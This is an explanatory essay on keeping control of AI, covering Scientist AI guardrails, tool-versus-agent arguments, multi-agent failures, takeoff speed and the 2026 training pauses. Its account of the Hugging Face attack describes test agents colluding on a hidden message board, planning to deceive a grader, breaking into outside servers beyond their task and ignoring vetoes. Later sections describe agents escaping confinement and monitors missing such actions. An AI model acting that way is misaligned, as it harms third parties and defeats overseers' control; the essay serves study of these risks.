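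Language models learn to continue text written by people, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. The Scientist AI's design would also prevent this by recording "someone wrote that X" separately from "X is true", and treating what people write as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate. Its training would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, so it would have no incentive to influence anyone.

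Predictions can still influence events by accident. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might make supporters of the other candidate stay at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

They think a hidden agenda is unlikely to survive training because it would make a theory longer. The system halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so ten bits of hidden instructions would reduce that probability by a factor of 1,024. They say this threat needs more research.

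In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero released a more formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As an illustration, if a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. Training that rewarded influence could produce all the errors together, so the proof requires training to ignore the consequences of answers.

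The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It also assumes a process for separating claims from facts, which Bengio and colleagues describe only as a set of requirements. When LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA on July 27, it said the resources would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. The proof is therefore good evidence that the idea is coherent, but it doesn't show that a working version would be safe or as useful as an agent.

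### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), Aguirre proposes that developers should not build systems of any design that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence until they can guarantee that such systems are secure. Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of the three.

An AI system is easier to control if it lacks intelligence, generality or autonomy. An unintelligent system is easier to outwit, a narrow one lacks the skills to resist people in areas outside its field, and a passive one needs people's cooperation. A protein structure predictor is highly intelligent in its field but narrow and passive. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, so even if it malfunctioned, it could not talk an engineer out of repairing it. A chat assistant may be intelligent and general, but it waits for people to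 act on what it writes.

Scientist AI would fit within this limit because it has very little autonomy. But autonomy is the easiest of the three to add later. An interactive version of Aguirre's essay describes current systems as already highly intelligent and general, with limited autonomy. If that is right, a developer might exceed the limit by giving an existing model new permissions, without further training.

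### Designing a drug both ways

Suppose a drug company wants a molecule that blocks an enzyme. It has a model that predicts how well molecules will work and a robotic laboratory that can make and test a batch in three days. The company expects to need ten rounds of testing.

If the company uses the model as a tool, chemists spend two days choosing from its suggestions and a safety officer takes a day to approve the batch. After the test, scientists take another day to check the results and decide whether to continue. An agent would choose the molecules, run the laboratory, interpret the results and begin the next round by itself. ARIA, a British funding agency, describes systems like this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). They generate hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to start again, but ARIA says the field is at an early stage.

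The company could also use an agent but require approval at three points, such as before the agent makes a new class of chemical. In this example, each approval takes a day.

| | Tool | Agent | Agent with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions, including the initial goal and final choice | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Time for ten rounds | 70 days | 30 days | 33 days |
| Points during the work where it waits for a person | 30 | 0 | 3 |

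The company can stop the work in all three cases. With the tool, the work stops if nobody does anything, but with the unsupervised agent, somebody has to notice a problem and intervene. If a contaminated sample makes a useless molecule look promising in the second round, the agent might spend weeks refining it. The scientists could catch the mistake within a day, though they may stop checking carefully if they have to approve thirty steps.

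The agent that needs approvals saves almost as much time as the one that doesn't. Three well-chosen approvals might prevent more harm than thirty routine ones, but only if the company knows in advance which steps are dangerous and the laboratory's software enforces the approvals.

Choosing a good experiment doesn't require an agent. Suppose a molecule kills diseased cells, and scientists consider two explanations equally likely: it blocks the enzyme, or it poisons cells in general. Repeating the same test would teach them nothing, because both theories predict that the cells will die. Testing cells that don't have the enzyme would settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI look for experiments with the greatest expected **information gain**:

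information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it

With two equally likely theories, the initial uncertainty is one bit. The expected gain is zero from the repeated test and one bit from the decisive test. People could then decide whether to run the decisive test. Similarly, Matteucci and colleagues expected that systems with little Property X could help discover drugs. They thought limits on that property would matter more for fully autonomous science, long-term strategy and some military operations.

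### Why agents might displace tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to their users and can become more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with the delay that people cause. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, removing them can make it at most this many times faster:

1 ÷ (1 − *h*)

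In the drug example, people account for four of the seven days in each round, so an agent is about 2.3 times as fast. If better robots cut the laboratory work from three days to one, people would account for four of the five days, and the agent would be five times as fast. The company therefore loses more by keeping people involved as the technology improves.

Gwern also does not think that human review always improves decisions. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. At first, strong human players made the teams better, but from about 2007 human errors, including clicking on the wrong move, decided more and more games.

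Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it sees only randomly chosen doses, it needs roughly 1,000 examples. If it can always test the middle of the remaining range, it needs about ten, because each test halves the range.

This is a good argument for feedback but a weaker one for autonomy. A technician could run those ten tests at the system's suggestion, and the system would learn just as much. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as software that chooses which part of an image to examine, involve choices inside a computer that give the software no power over the outside world.

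Gwern and Bengio's team both cite AlphaGo, but in support of opposite positions. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict human moves, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern treats this as evidence that agents have an advantage over tools. Bengio and colleagues compare it to their plan for a system that would learn from artificial data generated by its model of the world. AlphaGo could simulate practice games perfectly because the rules of Go fit on a page. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for the human body, so a drug model will still need real experiments, whether a person or an AI decides to run them.

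The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler replies that competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions, and that people can guide and monitor fast automated research from outside its central loop. That is plausible for a drug company choosing which disease to work on, since an extra week makes little difference, but it does not help in high-frequency trading, where any pause for human approval would be crippling.

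### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if tools remain competitive, someone can turn a tool such as a predictor into an agent with a fairly simple program. The program queries the predictor for what a capable agent would do next to achieve some goal, takes that action, feeds back the result and repeats. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor still has none of its own. If displaying a plan is a separate step, as in Karnofsky's distinction, a programmer can replace it with carrying the plan out.

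A tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a system asked for the best use of its owner's resources may count itself as one of those resources. Its best plan could then be for the owner to let it act alone. The owner would still have to agree, but might do so if the tool's earlier plans had worked well.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could build such a loop, deliberately or by accident. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action before it happens. For example, *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent proposing to install a software patch while a predictor forecasts the consequences. In the 2026 version of the design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the action:

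excess risk = log(odds of harm if the system acts) − log(odds of harm if it abstains)

It blocks the action if the excess is above a set limit. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 percent with the patch and 0.5 percent without it. The patch roughly doubles the odds of harm, so the excess is about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. If leaving the flaw unpatched were equally dangerous, the excess would be zero, even though the patch carried a risk.

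This arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary agent because people can read the program that pursues the goal, and a separate system checks what it does. But the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and the proof about the predictor doesn't cover everything a developer might build around it. A developer in a hurry could also leave out the guardrail. The design therefore helps careful developers avoid accidents, but does less to protect other people from careless ones.

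### A safe tool in the wrong hands

A model that chemists use to identify toxic molecules could also help a poisoner find them. Bostrom thought that even a perfectly working oracle could give its operator enormous and possibly illegitimate power. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write election propaganda.

Their guardrail could block answers to dangerous questions, which would help against an outside customer but much less against an owner who can switch it off. They accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for security, laws and international treaties. Drexler also expects the emphasis to shift from what advanced AI might choose to do to what people might choose to do with it.

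People can also lose control of a tool through carelessness. The tool's summary may leave out a serious drawback of its plan, and users check less as they come to trust it. If the company's chemists approve every list without reading it, they formally make 32 decisions but have very little influence over the drug. Tools mainly protect against active loss of control, in which a system works against its operators. They offer much less protection against passive loss of control like this, and a very reliable tool might make it more likely.

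### What the spread of agents proves

AI developers are deliberately building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and that building them makes business sense.

This partly supports Gwern's economic argument. Companies may buy agents hoping for savings that never come, and adoption doesn't show how often the agents wait for approval. A company that uses an agent to draft refunds for a clerk to sign has adopted an agent, but one closer to Karnofsky's tool than to Bostrom's sovereign. Drexler always expected companies to use agents for limited jobs, so only the spread of agents with broad, open-ended authority would be evidence against his view.

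The evidence that agents are more intelligent is weaker. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that handles research from the first idea to the finished paper, and one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. This shows that an agent can do the whole job, but not that it outperforms scientists using an equally good tool. Scientist AI is still in development, so buyers haven't yet had a chance to choose between it and agents.

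Adoption is also weak evidence about safety. A company that buys an agent gets the savings, while much of the harm from a serious failure could fall on other people, so it may choose the agent even if it knows a tool would be easier to control. Strong demand for agents makes a restriction like Aguirre's more expensive to introduce, but it is not evidence that the restriction would fail to reduce the danger.

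## What happens to control when many AI systems interact?

As more companies buy agents, those agents will deal with one another more often. Suppose twenty bicycle makers each have a purchasing agent that sensibly orders an extra month's supply of any part that looks scarce. When chains run low, one agent orders more. This reduces the suppliers' stocks, so the other nineteen agents order more too. The chains run out, although nobody is making more bicycles than before. Each company still controls its own agent, and no agent's log contains a mistake.

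The shortage is an example of emergent behaviour, which comes from how the parts of a system interact, so examining them one at a time does not reveal it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that parts that behave well don't always produce a good result for the whole. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form.

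### Four ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. A cascade, the fourth failure below, depends more on how the agents are connected.

- **Miscoordination:** Agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Two warehouse agents both want a delivery unpacked, but each leaves the job to the other.
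- **Conflict:** Agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although they would all gain from it. Two purchasing agents bid for the last chains until both would have done better to share them.
- **Collusion:** Agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. Suppliers' sales agents might learn that they all earn more if none of them cuts prices, without ever exchanging a message.
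- **Cascade:** One agent's failure causes others to fail. A wrong stock figure leads to a wrong order, which leads a supplier's agent to cancel deliveries to somebody else.

A remedy for one failure can make another worse. If the agents can talk freely, they can agree on who unpacks the delivery, but they can also fix prices.

### Too many combinations to test

A group of *n* agents contains this many pairs:

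*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Twenty purchasing agents form 190 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400. Testing those pairs one at a time, for a minute each, would take about 500 days. The 1,200 agents also form more than 287 million groups of three, and some failures, such as price-fixing rings, may require more than two agents. Most pairs in a real network never deal with each other, but people may not know in advance which ones will.

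More connections can also turn a small failure into a large one. Suppose a corrupted file has a 1 percent chance of passing from a failed agent to each agent it deals with. If every agent deals with 50 others, each failure causes half a further failure on average. In a large network, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

With 90 contacts per agent, the expected total is 10. With more than 100, each failure causes more than one other on average, so the file can spread through much of the network even though the agents are no less reliable than before.

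### Who can intervene

The bicycle makers could have prevented the shortage by agreeing to limit emergency orders, but none of them could have done so alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents are certain to share:

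- Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under **federated governance**, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- In **open environments**, agents meet on public infrastructure where no central authority governs them.

As an agent's interactions extend from its own company's agents to a marketplace and then to the open internet, more of the useful controls lie outside the organisation that deployed it. A company can rewrite its own agents' instructions, but it needs the marketplace operator's help to suspend a supplier's agent, and on the open internet there may be nobody to ask. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who could act on each risk and which risks no existing body can act on.

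### A cascade among simple programs

The US stock market had a cascade of this kind on May 6, 2010, long before there were AI agents. Share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent.

The two US market regulators reconstructed the "flash crash" in a joint report that September. An investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted a selling rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

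None of these programs needed to be clever or to disobey anyone. (The futures exchange disputed how much that one large order mattered, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day through orders he meant to cancel.)

An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied and began to recover, though some individual shares kept falling and a few sold for a cent. The circuit breakers that halt the whole stock market did not trigger because they required a 10 percent fall. Regulators soon added five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved too far too fast, and later replaced the pauses with limits on the prices at which those shares can trade. They also lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7 percent. These breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020.

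A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing which program is at fault. But it needs a number that shows trouble early, a place that all trades pass through, and someone with the authority to stop them. It can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, circuit breakers paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held many of the paused shares.

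### The attack on Hugging Face

An organisation can lose control of a group of AI agents even when it runs all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to break into a practice target through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

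Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that an internal service that supplied them with software could also hold messages, and they used it as a message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of one research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

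Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark expected. But they had read the research paper about the benchmark, and concluded that a grader would check their records and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them joined projects to deceive this grader. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might produce information for the group. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

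On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

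METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 percent. METR relied on AI systems for these classifications and did not check them in detail. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that many of the agents already had a way to produce the answers. If it is right, hiding the answer keys more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

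The agents were far from perfectly coordinated. They overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. The agents still managed to collude against the test, and each discovery on the message board spread to hundreds of other agents.

### How the attack ended

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. On June 27, an alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided the test could continue. After an outage and another alert in early July, OpenAI repaired the software service and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day.

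The attack began to wind down early on July 12, when many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents only on July 20, while investigating a July 19 alert about suspicious activity in its systems. It then stopped the tests.

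OpenAI could have shut down the test at any time during the attack, but it did not have an accurate picture of what the agents were doing together. The people in charge of its incident response had not understood the significance of the earlier messages, so they had no reason to use their controls.

### General ability without a general system

METR believes the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less certain how much the coordination helped overall, because some of it may have been a distraction. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to deceive their imaginary grader.

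Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, had already argued that a group of AI systems could become generally capable before any single system did. They call this "patchwork AGI" and cite Drexler's model of many specialised services as a forerunner. In their example, one agent needs a financial analysis it cannot produce alone. It has a second agent find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, then combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to form because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and using the most powerful model for every job would waste money.

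Patchwork AGI could be hard to recognise, because there would be no new model to test and perhaps no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve alone, in a growing range of fields. Patchwork AGI might also emerge suddenly if someone introduced a program much better at dividing work among existing agents.

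One proposal has four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Under this proposal, the market would be separate from the open internet, information would enter through vetted gateways, and humans would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such markets "sandbox economies", whose boundaries can be more or less permeable. If the boundary were fully permeable and nobody had planned the market, the agents would just be part of the human economy.

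The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in this kind of separation. OpenAI's software service was a controlled gateway, meant to keep the agents from connecting directly to the internet. The agents used it both to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. A gateway that every agent uses is a good place to monitor them, but its failure affects them all.

### The case for many limited systems

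Despite these dangers, a population of limited systems may be safer than one powerful agent. If each system has only some of the skills and permissions needed to do serious damage, a rogue system cannot do it alone. Systems can also check one another, as when one bank employee enters a payment and another approves it. If one system fails, its owner can replace it while the others keep running, whereas a fault in a single agent that runs everything affects the whole operation.

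The strength of this argument depends on whether a harmful act needs many agents or only one. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way out of confinement. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 70 percent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If that agent can share its method, the limits on the other 1,199 hardly matter. Something like this happened with the Hugging Face credentials, which only one agent had to find.

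Refusals have the same problem, because a refusal protects other people only if it can block the action. METR found an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but the attack continued. In another case, an agent considered e-mailing a researcher from someone else's account to ask for private data. It asked the group for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan. But nothing forced agents to ask or to wait for a reply. One agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

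The attack is therefore strong evidence that agents don't reliably restrain each other on their own. It is much weaker evidence that restraint would fail if people assigned some systems to check others and gave them the power to stop actions. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that a separate reviewing model, which it offers to customers but had not used here, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the records tested. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already knew about, and the agents had not been trying to deceive that reviewer.

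### When checks are independent

Tomašev and colleagues think their four layers would be robust enough if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. The same condition applies to systems that check each other. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss at least 5 percent, fifty times as many. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5 percent.

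The agents in the Hugging Face attack were far from independent, since nearly all of them were copies of one model, with the same training, the same kind of task and the same mistaken belief about the grader. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies may coordinate better because their goals are less likely to conflict. METR saw something similar when agents immediately understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense of. Similarity reduces miscoordination and conflict, but makes collusion easier and shared mistakes more likely.

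METR had this problem in its own investigation. It had too many records for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One played down a malicious change to Hugging Face's code partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR found no case of deliberate deception, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

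A population of limited systems is likely to be safer than one powerful agent if the systems that do the checking have different weaknesses from those they check, gain nothing from the group's success, and can block an action before it happens. Permissions also have to be narrow enough that the other agents can't exploit what one discovers, and someone must monitor the whole group and be able to stop it. Without these conditions, the single agent may be easier to control, because its developer can test it as a unit and knows what to switch off. That advantage disappears if the agent can evade its tests or resist being stopped, because there may be no other system able to contain it.

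Independence may be difficult to arrange. Two companies that buy their agents from different suppliers may still use the same underlying model, and models from different developers may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks. A network firewall works differently from an AI reviewer, so it is more likely than a second AI reviewer to fail independently of the first. But a sufficiently capable group of agents might get past both the firewall and the reviewer.

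## Does the speed of progress decide whether control can be kept?

Firewalls, reviewing models and other safeguards take time to design, test and install. If AI improves a lot in the meantime, people may finish a safeguard for a system no longer in use. The speed of progress alone doesn't decide whether people keep control, because that also depends on how fast they can respond. They can also lose control slowly, by coming to depend on AI without noticing.

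### Slow, continuous and discontinuous takeoff

Takeoffs can vary in length and smoothness. A **slow** takeoff lasts years or decades. In a **continuous** takeoff, each new system is only moderately better than the last. In a **discontinuous** takeoff, a system far more capable than any before it suddenly appears.

A continuous takeoff can still be fast. If some ability doubled every month, no single step would be a great surprise, but the ability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even a "slow" takeoff can be fast by historical standards. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes more than 20 years.

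Continuous progress helps because people can learn from weaker systems before dangerous ones arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats the Hugging Face attack as an early warning. The agents did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is right, developers had a clear warning but only a few months to act on it, and in a discontinuous takeoff they might get no warning.

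### How delay weakens oversight

Oversight is a loop in which people observe a system, decide what is wrong and correct it. Every step takes time, and some loops are much longer than others. OpenAI aims for its monitoring software to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity in a training run. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish a false alarm, and should pause the run if they can't. Monitoring at this speed adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

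Laws take much longer to pass. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Suppose a regulator starts work on a rule that engineers must review everything an AI coding agent produces before a company uses it. At that point, the best agents can do tasks that take a skilled engineer one hour, and an engineer can review the result in ten minutes. The regulator needs 18 months to consult companies, draft the rule and bring it into force. Over that time, the length of the tasks grows by this factor:

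growth = 2^(length of the process ÷ doubling time)

If task length doubles every seven months, it grows about 6-fold. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold, so agents can do tasks that take an engineer about three working days. If reviewing takes proportionally longer, each review now lasts almost four hours, and companies will have to hire many more reviewers or let the existing ones skim. The rule was sensible for the agents in use when the regulator started, but companies have since replaced them.

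An agent that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, because a task's length doesn't determine how much harm it does. Deleting a customer database takes a person seconds and does more harm than translating a novel, which takes months. The danger also depends on what the agent can access, what it tends to do, and how reliable it is. An agent that completes long tasks half the time would be a poor choice for a secret attack that a single mistake would expose, but good enough for a criminal who can try a thousand times.

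People can reduce the delay by speeding up oversight, as OpenAI did with its alerts, or by writing rules that don't depend on a particular generation of AI. For example, the regulator could require more reviewers as tasks get longer and let an agency adjust the numbers without a new law.

### Measuring the pace

The doubling times in this example come from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are close to four months.

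In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's figures therefore can't show whether progress has accelerated further since then.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, but the pace has been fairly steady since, at 14 to 16 points a year. The index tracks how fast models improve on tests, but a one-point gain does not correspond to a fixed change in how hard models are to control.

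### Is AI accelerating its own development?

AI progress might speed up if AI helped to build better AI, which could then help even more. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested that this process, now called recursive self-improvement, could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a smarter system gains by working on itself.

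In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of such loops by multiplying elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 percent change in another. If a model that is 10 percent better raises researchers' output by 5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5. If 10 percent more research makes the next model 8 percent better, the second elasticity is 0.8.

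strength of the loop: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

If the product is 0.4, a 10 percent improvement leads to another 4 percent, then 1.6 percent, and soon almost nothing. If it were above 1, each round would add more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the real feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but are getting stronger. They also warn that AI may get better at the tests developers use in AI research without improving at other valuable work.

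Developers' own figures show AI doing much more of their research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. At Anthropic, engineers' quarterly code output has grown roughly eightfold in a few years, as Scientific American reported, and Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

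These figures measure activity better than they measure progress. If coding took up 40 percent of a project and became eight times faster, the project would finish only about 1.5 times as fast, because the rest would take as long as before. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to become the main bottlenecks. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of its agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. The agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

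Amodei believes AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. Several findings are evidence against a speedup that large. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace, and Epoch's index was still on its earlier trend in September.

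But a steady trend would not rule out a strengthening loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares how strongly AI helps to improve AI with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the improvements compound. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast while the number stays below 1, for instance because companies buy more computers.

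There is good evidence that AI speeds up parts of AI research, but only weak evidence that the process already sustains itself. Anyone who waits for a clear acceleration before preparing may start too late. It would be safer to measure directly how much each model contributes to the next and how long each development cycle takes.

### What the pauses of 2026 proved

Oversight can also catch up if developers pause for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly reinforcement learning or pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

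| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until August 28 | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests in which agents tried to escape |
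| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects, product releases |

Pausing one activity may not slow research overall. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used 59 percent less computing power the following week. But researchers used more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so total use in these workloads hardly changed. The restriction may still have made the work safer if those other models were less dangerous.

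The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape confinement, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1. The pause clearly helped in this case, because OpenAI closed escape routes that models in its next training runs might have used.

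Outsiders had little part in deciding whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

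Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and that Anthropic released two new models on November 9. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because its stock market prospectus had already told investors about a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

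In all three cases, the developer decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop a particular activity within days and keep it stopped for weeks. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could do so for a year while a rival overtook it. OpenAI said that even its 11-day pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

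Governments can also force companies to stop. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But it is much easier to check that a company has withdrawn a product than that it has stopped an internal training run.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because no such tools existed and no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

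Amodei's September essay argues for using such tools. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or dangerous agents. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models show these problems, he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

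His plan starts with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, outside evaluation is the most relevant to the delay problem, because evaluators could notice a fault while a model was still in training.

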